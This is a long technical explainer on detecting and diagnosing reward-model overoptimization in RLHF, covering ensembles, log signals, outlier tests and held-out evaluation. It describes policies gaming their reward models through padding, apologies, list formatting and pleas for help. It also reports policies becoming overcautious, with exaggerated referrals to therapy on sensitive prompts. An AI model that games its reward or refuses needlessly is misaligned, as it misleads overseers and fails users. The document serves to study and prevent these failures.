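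Stiennon and colleagues found an example of such a feature in their summarization experiments. They tested their reward models on posts from a part of Reddit where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a human-written summary made it worse, but their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Many of the overoptimized summaries also end with pleas for help. PPO can amplify this kind of weakness, though the connection here is only suggestive because the policy that wrote those summaries was trained against a different version of the reward model.

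### Noisy labels and disagreeing reward models

The simulated study used noise-free labels, which no human dataset offers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between annotators. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold reward model 7 billion, and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They report that the earlier results hold qualitatively in their setup. The 2025 experiments by Wolf and colleagues also replicated the results, with the gold score collapsing at high KL in the first round.

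Coste and colleagues tested whether using several reward models could catch errors in any one of them. They trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The next table uses invented scores for two responses and a variance coefficient of 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
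|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Mean | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.88 | 2.50 |

The mean prefers response A because a single reward model overrates it. The two conservative rules prefer response B.

In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (λ = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required λ = 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. If a penalty acted purely as early stopping, some coefficient should have stopped the single-model runs near their flat peak with little loss of gold score. Either no tested coefficient did this, or the penalty also affected training in other ways.

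Reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree most on responses like those in the data, so growing disagreement between the five models suggests that the policy had found unfamiliar responses whose scores depended on chance details of training. When PPO optimized the models' mean score with noisy labels, the variance between their scores started much higher than with clean labels and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. The variance grew by only about 20% when PPO also penalized it.

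However, an ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. If they all learned to overrate long answers, all five scores for a long answer would be too high, and neither conservative rule would correct them.

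## Warning signs in the training log

When PPO exploits a reward model, the policy's text changes, which can shift logged quantities such as its length, perplexity, KL from the reference and score distribution. Monitoring these requires no new judgments of quality. But they can all change in healthy runs too, so they are more useful for deciding when to inspect a run than for diagnosing what is wrong with it.

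### A collapse behind a smooth loss

Zheng and colleagues looked for metrics that would reveal a failing run without human or GPT-4 evaluation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with plain PPO on Chinese prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, sampling 128 responses per step.

The training loss converged smoothly and the reward model score kept rising. But the score did not track the policy's win rate against the SFT model, which is the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the policy's response. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, a failure the paper calls pattern collapse.

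Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad policies and found that response length, perplexity and KL from the reference all changed markedly when the score and the evaluations diverged. The collapsed policy wrote longer responses throughout and had lower perplexity on them. Its scores also developed a long tail on validation prompts, so its behavior had changed on unseen prompts too.

The study shows that these metrics move in a failing run, but it gives no thresholds and doesn't count false alarms. Early in training, length and perplexity shifted in much the same way under every PPO variant the team tested, including the stable ones. Early fluctuations were also common, and the team suspects they occur while the value model is still learning.

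A run that looks stable in the log can also collapse later. Clipping the normalized rewards to ±0.3 kept training stable for a while, but the metrics continued to rise, and Zheng and colleagues infer that longer training would have led to the same collapse.

### Response length

Response length usually rises early because it is an easy way to raise the score. For example, in the test comparisons where the Chinese reward model used by Zheng and colleagues disagreed most with people, it preferred notably longer responses, some of which contained made-up facts.

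Longer responses can still be better. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* evaluated a public 7-billion-parameter PPO model from AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF experiments. The PPO model won 46.7% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, while the SFT model won 37.0%. The paper also checked the facts in biographies of 183 people written by both models.

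| | SFT model | PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per biography | 121 | 248 |
| Facts per biography | 19.3 | 37.1 |
| Share of facts that were correct | 39.7% | 34.5% |

The extra length came mostly from additional facts rather than padding, since the number of tokens per fact only rose from 6.3 to 6.7. Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 8 correct and 12 incorrect facts per biography before PPO, and 13 correct and 24 incorrect after it. The responses became both more informative and less reliable, and a length curve can't distinguish between these changes.

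In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide another example, using RLOO instead of PPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen reward model and against their own, which also uses the policy's internal activations and receives small updates during training. With the frozen reward model, responses grew by 43% and the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. With their reward model, responses grew by 31% and the win rate rose to 24.8%. Quality therefore improved as responses got longer in both runs, but it improved more in the run with less growth in length.

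A flat length curve isn't reassuring either. In the low-rank adaptation paper's PPO runs, length mostly stopped growing after about 100 steps, while KL kept rising and the win rate began to fall.

### Perplexity, entropy and KL

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On the policy's own samples, that average estimates the policy's entropy per token, so the perplexity and entropy curves contain nearly the same information. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to an entropy of 1.39 nats per token, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to 0.69 nats.

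Entropy also falls in healthy runs, as it did in the math and coding runs described earlier. A fall is more worrying if it continues after the score's rise has slowed, or if responses to different prompts start using the same phrases.

Some trainers add an entropy bonus to the objective to keep the policy's output varied. The entropy curve then partly reflects the bonus, so it is a weaker signal. Zheng and colleagues found the bonus hard to tune. Training failed after a 10% change in one threshold, and they recommend a KL penalty instead.

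Entropy also helps with interpreting KL, because per-token KL is the difference between two averages over the policy's samples:

KL = E[−log π_ref] − E[−log π]

The first term measures how improbable the text is under the reference model, and the second is the policy's entropy. The examples below are invented, with values in nats per token.

| Policy | Improbability under the reference | Entropy | KL |
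|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| More certain, with familiar text | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Equally certain, with less familiar text | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Stuck in an unfamiliar pattern | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The second and third policies have the same KL, but the second mostly writes text that the reference model already found likely. The third has moved towards text that the reference model rarely produces, where the reward model is more likely to be extrapolating. The last policy resembles the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw, with low perplexity and responses outside the reward model's training distribution. The trainer already has both log-probabilities, so plotting the two terms separately adds almost no computation. This split follows from the definition of KL but hasn't been tested as a detector, so its best use is for choosing which responses to read.

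KL also rises in healthy runs. Huang and colleagues report higher KL with their adaptive reward model than with the frozen one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the adaptive model also led to a length-controlled win rate of 34.5%, versus 28.4% with the frozen model.

Responses can improve even when KL stays low. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, Zheng and colleagues saw a significant gain in response quality at almost zero KL. Once you have ruled out the bugs described earlier, a sudden change in the KL curve is therefore more informative than its level.

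### The tail of the scores

The mean score can hide a small group of responses that exploit the reward model. Suppose all 512 responses in a batch score 2, and in a later batch 26 of the 512 contain a pattern that raises their score to 8 while the rest still score 2. The mean rises to 2.3, which looks like ordinary progress, and the median stays at 2. Logging the median and the 99th percentile alongside the mean would reveal the change.

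In the Zheng study, the distribution of scores kept the same shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. The team argues that different prompts have different maximum rewards, so the best policy should appear before the collapse. If they are right, the tail confirms that training has gone too far, but it may appear too late to be an early warning.

Reward exploitation doesn't always produce a tail of high scores. If the policy learns to add a phrase that the reward model scores highly to every response, all the scores may rise by a similar amount, which shifts the whole distribution. A tail can also be harmless, for instance if the policy has become much better at one kind of prompt. Reading the highest-scoring responses is the quickest way to check whether the policy is exploiting the reward model.

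The spread of reward scores across responses to the same prompt is also worth logging. Huang and colleagues report that reward models often gave such responses nearly identical scores, especially late in training, when the responses had become more alike. A narrow spread could mean saturation, with all the responses about equally good, or that they all exploit the same flaw in the reward model.

### The ratio of √KL to reward

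The low-rank adaptation paper proposes a signal that combines two curves. Its experiments used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices equal to about 0.2% of the parameters. A pool of language models compared the trained model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

Reward, win rate and response length all rose with KL up to about step 100 and a KL of 0.12. After that, the win rate fell while length changed little. The paper found the best win rates at KL values between 0.05 and 0.12. These values are per token, and the paper computed them from the models' full next-token distributions on 28,000 sampled tokens. For a 200-token response, that range is 10 to 24 nats in total. Applying the 0.12 limit to a log that sums KL over the response would therefore stop training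 almost immediately.

The size of the decline is uncertain. The paper reports that win rates dropped significantly beyond 0.12, but also that most of them plateaued after step 100. Runs without a KL penalty still had win rates of 47% to 49%, although their KL at step 180 was about six times that of runs with the standard penalty. LoRA may limit harmful changes to the policy, and the team lacked the hardware to repeat the test with full fine-tuning.

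In these runs, reward grew roughly linearly with √KL. To see where this relation would fail, the team trained a policy to increase its KL. Once √KL passed 0.4 (a KL of 0.16 nats per token), the reward levelled off or fell. The paper therefore suggests monitoring the ratio of √KL to reward as a sign of overoptimization.

The proposal has a serious weakness, because the ratio changes when the reward stops keeping up with KL, but overoptimization begins when true quality stops keeping up. In these experiments, the win rate started to fall above 0.12 nats per token (a √KL of 0.35), while the reward was still on its straight line. The simulated study described earlier showed the same pattern. Overoptimization can therefore occur while the ratio is steady. A change in the ratio mainly indicates that the policy is drifting without gaining much reward.

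The ratio also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, so it makes sense to divide √KL by the gain in score since the start. Even then, the ratio is less sensitive than the slope between recent checkpoints. In the invented log used earlier to calculate slopes, √KL divided by the gain rises from 2.0 at 36 nats to 2.5 at 64 nats, while the slope of reward against √KL falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

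### Outliers inside the reward model

Another group of methods looks at the internal representation that the reward model uses to score a response. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model that makes this representation easier to monitor. It first compresses the prompt and response into a vector and then computes the score from that vector. Its training objective is to maximize

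I(S; Y) − c·I(X; S | Y)

X is the text, S is the vector, Y is the human preference and c is a weight. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors vectors that predict what people prefer, and the second penalizes any other information about the text. The objective is meant to discard features such as length when they don't help predict preferences.

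When a run overoptimized its reward, many of the policy's responses became outliers in this space. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in a reward model without the compression. Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far the distribution of the policy's responses has shifted, and they suggest using it to choose training settings or decide when to stop early.

They also tested the reward model in a simulated PPO setup with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score declined while the proxy reward rose, and the problem was worse when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. These results support InfoRM as a reward model, but they don't show how accurately the index detects overoptimization.

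Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test:

1. Pass responses from the SFT model through the reward model, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors.
2. For each response from the current policy, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of its vector z from that mean: d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
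3. If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large.
4. Flag the response if this probability is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The share of responses flagged is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, and a higher share indicates more severe exploitation.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the SFT responses vary in each direction. Suppose the vectors have two independent coordinates, with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5. The points (2.8, 0.2) and (2, 2) are about equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But their values of d² are 8 and 20, which correspond to probabilities of 0.018 and 0.00005. With a threshold of 0.01, the test flags only the second point.

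This threshold would flag about 1% of responses even from an unchanged SFT model, or about five in a batch of 512. Real vectors won't be exactly normally distributed, so it is safer to measure the baseline rate on a fresh set of SFT responses.

Miao and colleagues found that outliers were linked to exploitation across four language models and 15 datasets, and that normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to the SFT distribution. They used GPT-4 to identify exploitative responses, so GPT-4's mistakes also affect the method. An outlier is only a response unlike the SFT model's, so a policy that learned a better way to answer might also produce outliers. A policy could also exploit a habit the SFT model already had without producing any. The method requires training this particular kind of reward model, which makes it hard to add to a run already in progress.

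### Hidden states and a policy that learned to apologize

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. An apology adds only a few words, so the length curve might barely change. Counting common phrases in each batch would be a simple way to detect this kind of repetition.

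They also tested whether the policy's hidden states, the activations it computes for each token, differ between exploitative and normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight exploitative and eight normal ones. They then averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response's tokens and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

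| Responses compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two exploitative responses | 0.67 |
| Two normal responses | 0.75 |
| One exploitative and one normal response | 0.45 |

The two kinds of response clearly differ on average. But people had already sorted them, so the test doesn't show how well a detector would find exploitative responses on its own or how many normal ones it would flag. A practical detector would also need examples of the exploit, which are unlikely to be available the first time it occurs.

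Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same text changed significantly between training steps. A drop in hidden-state similarity between checkpoints could therefore come from changes in the model's weights, even if its responses stayed the same. Passing all the responses through one frozen model would avoid this.

### Reading the signals together

Several signals changing at once deserve more attention than any one changing alone, especially after the first fast rise in reward. The combination of low perplexity, a jump in KL and a new tail in the score distribution resembles the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed. The table is only a guide to what to check, and confirming that quality has fallen requires an independent evaluation.

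| Signal | Explanation in a healthy run | Explanation in a failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth training loss | Stable updates | Stable updates towards an exploit |
| Longer responses | More useful content | Padding or additional errors |
| Length levels off while KL rises | Improvements unrelated to length | Continued drift as quality falls |
| Falling perplexity and entropy | The policy has learned which responses score well | The policy is stuck in a few fixed patterns |
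| Steady rise in KL | Normal improvement | Movement into text that the reward model judges poorly |
| Sudden jump in KL | A few unusual responses in one batch | Pattern collapse or a bug |
| Long tail of high scores | Much better answers to some prompts | A few responses exploit the reward model |
| Nearly equal scores for the same prompt | Saturation | All the responses use the same exploit |
| √KL grows faster than the gain in score | Little reward left to gain | Drift that adds no reward, or stalled optimization |
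| More outliers in the reward model's representation | New kinds of good response | Exploitation of features that the reward model overrates |

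## How to tell saturation from overfitting

A training log can show that a run has changed without showing whether its responses have become better or worse. Measuring that requires scores from outside the training loop: scores on held-out prompts, scores from a reward model that wasn't used to train the policy, and human ratings. Together with a few small experiments on the run, these scores distinguish four states that can look alike on a reward curve.

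### Four states and an overloaded word

In saturation, the reward model score and true quality have both leveled off, and the run can end because more training wouldn't improve the policy. In stalled optimization, the score has also stopped rising, but fixing the training setup, for instance a learning rate that has become too small, could still improve the policy. In prompt overfitting, the score keeps rising on the training prompts but not on unseen ones, so the run needs more prompts or fewer passes through them. In overoptimization, the score rises on unseen prompts too, while true quality stays flat or falls. More prompts wouldn't help because the error is in the reward model.

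People use "overfitting" for both prompt overfitting and overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues, for example, say that in overoptimization, models "overfit to the reward function", and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the word for a growing disagreement between two reward models. The shared term makes some sense because both problems involve a failure to generalize from a finite sample. An RLHF run learns from a sample of prompts and a sample of human comparisons. The policy can learn habits that only work on the sampled prompts, and it can exploit errors that the reward model picked up from the sampled comparisons.

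Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. In overfitting, he writes, the training and held-out metrics measure the same task on different data, and only the training metric improves. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning reward, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, he adds that the score also rises on the validation set, and calls this a measurement problem. So you can't detect overoptimization by holding out prompts, the standard defense against overfitting in supervised learning.

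### Three gaps

Three comparisons help to locate the fault.

- The prompt gap is the training reward model's score on training prompts minus its score on unseen prompts. It grows when the policy overfits its prompts.
- The reward model gap is the training reward model's score minus a held-out reward model's score, for the same responses to unseen prompts. It grows when the policy exploits errors that the held-out model doesn't share.
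- The human gap is the held-out reward model's score minus people's judgment of the same responses. It grows when the policy exploits errors that both reward models share.

All the scores need a common zero point and unit first. One way to align both is to express every score as a gain over the SFT model:

1. Take a set of human comparisons that neither reward model trained on. For each reward model, find the multiplier for its scores that makes its predicted probabilities fit people's choices best.
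2. On each prompt, pair the checkpoint's response with one from the SFT model. Any constant in the scores then cancels.
3. Average the win probabilities that each reward model predicts for the checkpoint. On the unseen prompts, have people choose between the same pairs.
4. Convert each average win rate w into points with ln(w/(1 − w)), which inverts the Bradley-Terry formula.

Step 3 averages probabilities because people's choices are noisy. If every response scored one point higher than its counterpart, counting the higher scores would give a win rate of 100%, but the reward model gives only a 73% probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response.

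The next table shows four invented checkpoints, one in each state. Gains are in points over the SFT model.

| | Saturation | Stalled optimization | Prompt overfitting | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model, training prompts | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Training reward model, unseen prompts | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Held-out reward model, unseen prompts | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
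| People, unseen prompts | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompt gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward model gap | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Human gap | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Change in first row over the last 100 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in people's judgment over the last 100 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The prompt-overfitted and overoptimized runs look almost equally successful on their training prompts. On unseen prompts, the prompt-overfitted run loses nearly half its gain, and all three evaluators give roughly the same estimate of the remaining gain. The overoptimized run keeps its score on unseen prompts, but only when scored by the reward model used to train it. People still prefer it to the SFT model in 69% of comparisons, down from 75% a hundred steps earlier.

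If the held-out reward model shared the flaw the policy exploits, it might give the overoptimized checkpoint 2.8 points instead of 1.4. The reward model gap would shrink to 0.1 and the human gap would grow to 2.0, so the run would look healthy without human ratings.

The saturated and stalled runs both have small gaps and flat scores. The stalled run has gained less, but in a real project nobody knows how much a better setup would have gained, so the gaps can't be used to tell the two states apart.

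A gap between the optimized reward model's score and a held-out model's score at a single checkpoint isn't enough to diagnose overoptimization either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, treats this gap as the measure of overoptimization, but using it alone to decide when to stop would end some runs too early. In the earlier example with independent noise, the gap between proxy and gold scores widened throughout while the gold score kept rising. A large gap points to overoptimization only once the held-out score or human ratings have stopped rising, which is why the table includes changes over time.

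Detecting a small gap also takes many comparisons. With 400 human comparisons and a win rate near 70%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, or about 0.11 points on this scale. That is small enough to distinguish a human gap of 0.6 from zero, but not a gap of 0.1. The fall of 0.3 points in the last row is less certain than the 0.6 gap, because the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 0.15.

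### Two halves of the preference data

Anthropic measured the reward model gap by splitting its comparisons in half and training reward models of seven sizes on each half. It trained policies with PPO only against reward models from one half, the "train" models, and scored them throughout training with reward models from the other half, the "test" models. In one set of runs, described earlier, all seven policies trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Seven test models scored each of the seven policies, which gave 49 evaluations per set.

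*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that the train and test scores agreed closely at first and diverged later in all cases, with the test model giving the lower score. They diverged at about 150,000 training samples, which would be about 290 steps in batches of 512.

The paper reports that the test score fell behind the train score after 150,000 samples, but this number probably doesn't transfer to other projects. Anthropic limited responses in these runs to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in its other experiments, which left the policies little room to exploit length. It also made two passes over each batch of samples, and a different number of passes would have changed how far the policy moved per sample. The scores could also diverge well before true quality peaks, so divergence alone doesn't mean that quality is declining.

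Larger reward models were more robust. Small policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter one. After 200,000 samples, the test score also rose more steeply with policy size when the test model was larger, which Anthropic takes as a sign that larger reward models are better at distinguishing good policies from weaker ones. This second result is harder to interpret, because a test model with more spread-out scores would give a steeper slope on the same responses.

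In its experiment, Anthropic drew the policy's prompts from the comparison data and says that the policy had not seen the test model's half. The prompts may therefore have been familiar to the train model but new to the test model. Using prompts that appear in neither half removes this difference.

### How much of the human gap is real

Anthropic also compared reward model scores with people's choices. In later runs, crowdworkers talked with snapshots of the policy from different points in training and, at each turn, chose between responses from two of them. Anthropic converted these choices into Elo ratings, where one point of reward model score equals about 174 Elo points. The ratings improved a lot over training, but considerably less than the reward model predicted.

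Part of this discrepancy came from the evaluation. The reward model's prediction was based on single responses at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers judged conversations in which the tested snapshots wrote every response. When Anthropic had the reward model score the crowdworkers' conversations, the two measurements came closer together. The paper attributes "a significant proportion" of the discrepancy to this difference in conversations, but gives no figure in the text.

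Anthropic names another possible cause that doesn't involve exploitation. Suppose snapshot A beats B by two points and B beats C by two. The scores imply that A beats C by four, but people's preferences may not add up that way, and the real lead is probably smaller. Reward model errors on the policy's own responses account for some of the rest. People can avoid both complications by judging the same responses that the reward models scored, each paired with a response from the same baseline model.

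### An average can hide two states

A policy can be overoptimized on one kind of prompt and undertrained on another. Early in its project, Anthropic noticed that many of its policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Anthropic split held-out prompts into helpfulness prompts, which were requests for ordinary assistance, and red-teaming prompts, which were meant to provoke harmful answers. It tracked the reward model's scores for a 52-billion-parameter policy on each kind and compared them with the scores of the responses in its human comparison data.

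The policy's score on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper tail of the data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its score on helpfulness prompts was still within the normal range. Anthropic concluded that the policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably still underoptimized for helpfulness. It inferred this from where the scores fell, not from separate human ratings, but the policy's exaggerated responses are consistent with this conclusion.

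This happened partly because harmlessness is easier to learn. A flat refusal often scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, whereas a helpful answer takes much more skill. Data collection made the problem worse. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent response to a harmful request looks like. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. It also planned to collect harmlessness comparisons in which people choose the best response.

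A single average would have hidden this difference between kinds of prompts. Suppose that over 100 steps, human ratings rise by 0.4 points on helpfulness prompts and fall by 0.4 points on sensitive ones. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the average stays flat and the run may look saturated. Stopping would give up further gains in helpfulness, and continuing would make the evasive responses worse. Calculating the three gaps separately for each major kind of prompt would show that the run needs a different mix of prompts.

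### Changing the training settings

Saturation and stalled optimization look alike in the training curves, so telling them apart requires changing a setting. The safest way is to continue training from two copies of the checkpoint, one with only that setting changed and the other unchanged as a control.

Lowering the penalty coefficient λ or raising the learning rate tests whether either setting is limiting the score. If the score stays flat under both changes while KL grows, the policy is still changing but not gaining reward, which suggests saturation. If the score rises, the old setting was limiting it.

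Lowering the KL coefficient λ lets the policy move further from the reference model, so the score usually rises even if the gain is spurious. To show that the run had stalled, the held-out reward model or human raters also have to rate the new checkpoint higher than the control. If they rate it lower, the old penalty was limiting overoptimization.

A policy can keep improving after its KL levels off, so sometimes a run only needs more time. For this reason, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained each policy roughly to convergence at a given λ before comparing KL and reward. A flat KL curve with a slowly rising score is a reason to continue the control run before changing anything.

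Random variation can look like an effect of the change. For final training runs, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, narrowing the range, and then repeating the best few settings with several random seeds. A diagnostic test can be smaller, but if a single branch beats its control slightly, the difference may be due to the random seed. Evaluation also adds noise. Lambert reports figures from the open Olmo 3 project, where repeated runs of each benchmark on the same models had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and 0.22 on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. A one-point improvement on AlpacaEval after a change of learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

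Benchmarks that post-training barely affects are still useful for finding bugs. Lambert writes that scores on these benchmarks can drop by 10 to 20 points when something in the setup is badly broken. If the reward is flat and the MMLU score has dropped that much, it makes sense to look for a bug before tuning the learning rate.

### Searching near the checkpoint with best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling can test for better responses without training the policy further. The checkpoint generates, say, 16 responses to each unseen prompt, and the training reward model scores them. The held-out reward model and people then compare the highest-scoring response with one chosen at random from the same 16.

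Meta used part of this idea in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models. It plotted the highest and the median reward among up to 100 samples per prompt, and interpreted the difference between them as the potential gain from training on the best response. But this difference mainly shows how much the scores vary, whether or not the reward model is right. The useful information is how much of the added score other evaluators confirm, as in these invented results:

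| Added score, training reward model | Added score, held-out reward model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Saturation, or a policy that has lost its variety |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | Better responses are within reach, so the run has stalled or isn't finished |
| 1.2 | 0.0 | The training reward model can no longer recognize better responses |

In the second row, three quarters of the added score also appears in the held-out model's score. PPO should be able to make those better responses more common, so a flat reward curve would suggest a problem with the setup. In the third row, making the selected responses more common would raise only the training score, so there is little reason to continue training against this reward model, even if the run hasn't yet declined.

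The test only finds responses that the policy already writes fairly often, so a small added score doesn't prove that no better policy exists.

The sampling temperature also matters, because a low temperature makes responses more alike and can make an unfinished policy look saturated. Meta found that temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward with 10 to 100 samples for one of its models after RLHF. The best temperature had shifted during RLHF, so one chosen for the SFT model may be wrong for a later checkpoint.

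### Labeling fresh samples

A more direct test of the reward model is to sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have people choose between them, and measure how often the reward model predicts their choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the difference between prediction quality on the training data's distribution and on the optimized policy's responses the "reward-model generalization gap". If accuracy stays high on fresh samples, a higher score is still evidence of a better response. If accuracy falls close to 50%, which is chance, PPO is mostly optimizing the reward model's errors.

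A moderate fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because pairs from a better policy are often harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model was trained on comparisons from all stages of the project, but its accuracy still fell from 74% on responses from the early models to 70% when those models used best-of-n sampling, and to 67% on responses from models trained with RLHF. In the summarization experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers also agreed less on PPO summaries. Having two people label some of the same pairs shows how much agreement is possible.

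Calibration helps show whether the pairs are hard to judge or the reward model is faulty. If the responses are close in quality, a good reward model should give them similar scores and predict win probabilities near 50%. If it predicts 80% for a group of pairs and people agree only 55% of the time, it is overconfident about text that the policy now produces. In a related test, Meta had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores were generally well calibrated with the ratings.

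The test needs a few hundred labels to be informative. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 3 points. A fall of 7 points would be fairly convincing, but a fall of 3 could be chance.

Prompt overfitting is easier to test for because the test needs no labels. You can continue training on new prompts from the same source and see whether the score drops as soon as they are introduced. If it does, and the two sets were about equally difficult for the SFT model, the policy had learned something specific to the old prompts. More prompts are often easy to obtain. Anthropic added 369,000 prompts to its original 137,000 by showing a language model about ten good human-written queries at a time and having it write similar ones. PPO learned about equally efficiently on both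 kinds.

### When evaluators share an error

The reward model gap can reveal only errors that the two reward models don't share. Anthropic says its experiments with split data "are not conclusive" because the train and test models might fail in the same ways.

Collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's responses wouldn't eliminate the reward model's errors on a later policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes a reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly and learns only from the SFT model's responses. With unlimited data, training finds the best fit to people's judgments of those responses, but this is generally not the best fit for the responses of a later policy.

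In Anthropic's experiment, if each half of the data were unlimited, both reward models would therefore settle on that best fit. The gap between them would be zero, and both would mis-score the later policy in the same way. The two-halves method detects errors that depend on which comparisons each model was trained on, but it misses errors that come from the kind of data both were trained on.

Anthropic regards human comparisons of policy snapshots as the more rigorous test, and used split data because new human judgments are slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each comparison the weight

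w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π_SFT(y₁|x) · π_SFT(y₂|x)]

where π is the current policy and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. If the policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. If it is 100 times less likely to write either, the comparison counts a ten-thousandth as much. Far from the SFT model, a few comparisons can therefore dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this noise but adds some bias. In a simple two-dimensional task, standard PPO stagnated early, and retraining the reward model in this way allowed the policy to keep improving. Ackermann and colleagues also report better final policies than standard PPO on summarization and chatbot tasks.

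Reward models can also share errors because of their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. On validation data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. After PPO, they disagreed more about the policy's responses, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

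In a best-of-n experiment, one reward model chose the response and others scored it. The scores were much higher from reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one that chose the response than from those that did not. Eisenstein and colleagues infer that Anthropic's split may have understated reward exploitation, because both of its reward models started from models with the same pretraining data. A held-out reward model is therefore more informative if it starts from a different pretrained model and is trained on different comparisons.

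Different pretraining runs still don't remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against ensembles of five reward models. The ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best, but their policies still exploited features that every member rewarded:

- About half of the helpful assistant's responses ended up in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
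- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Some researchers suggest that reward model ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction. Tracking simple features of the policy's outputs, such as list format, and comparing them with the preference data can reveal an exploit even if all the reward models agree.

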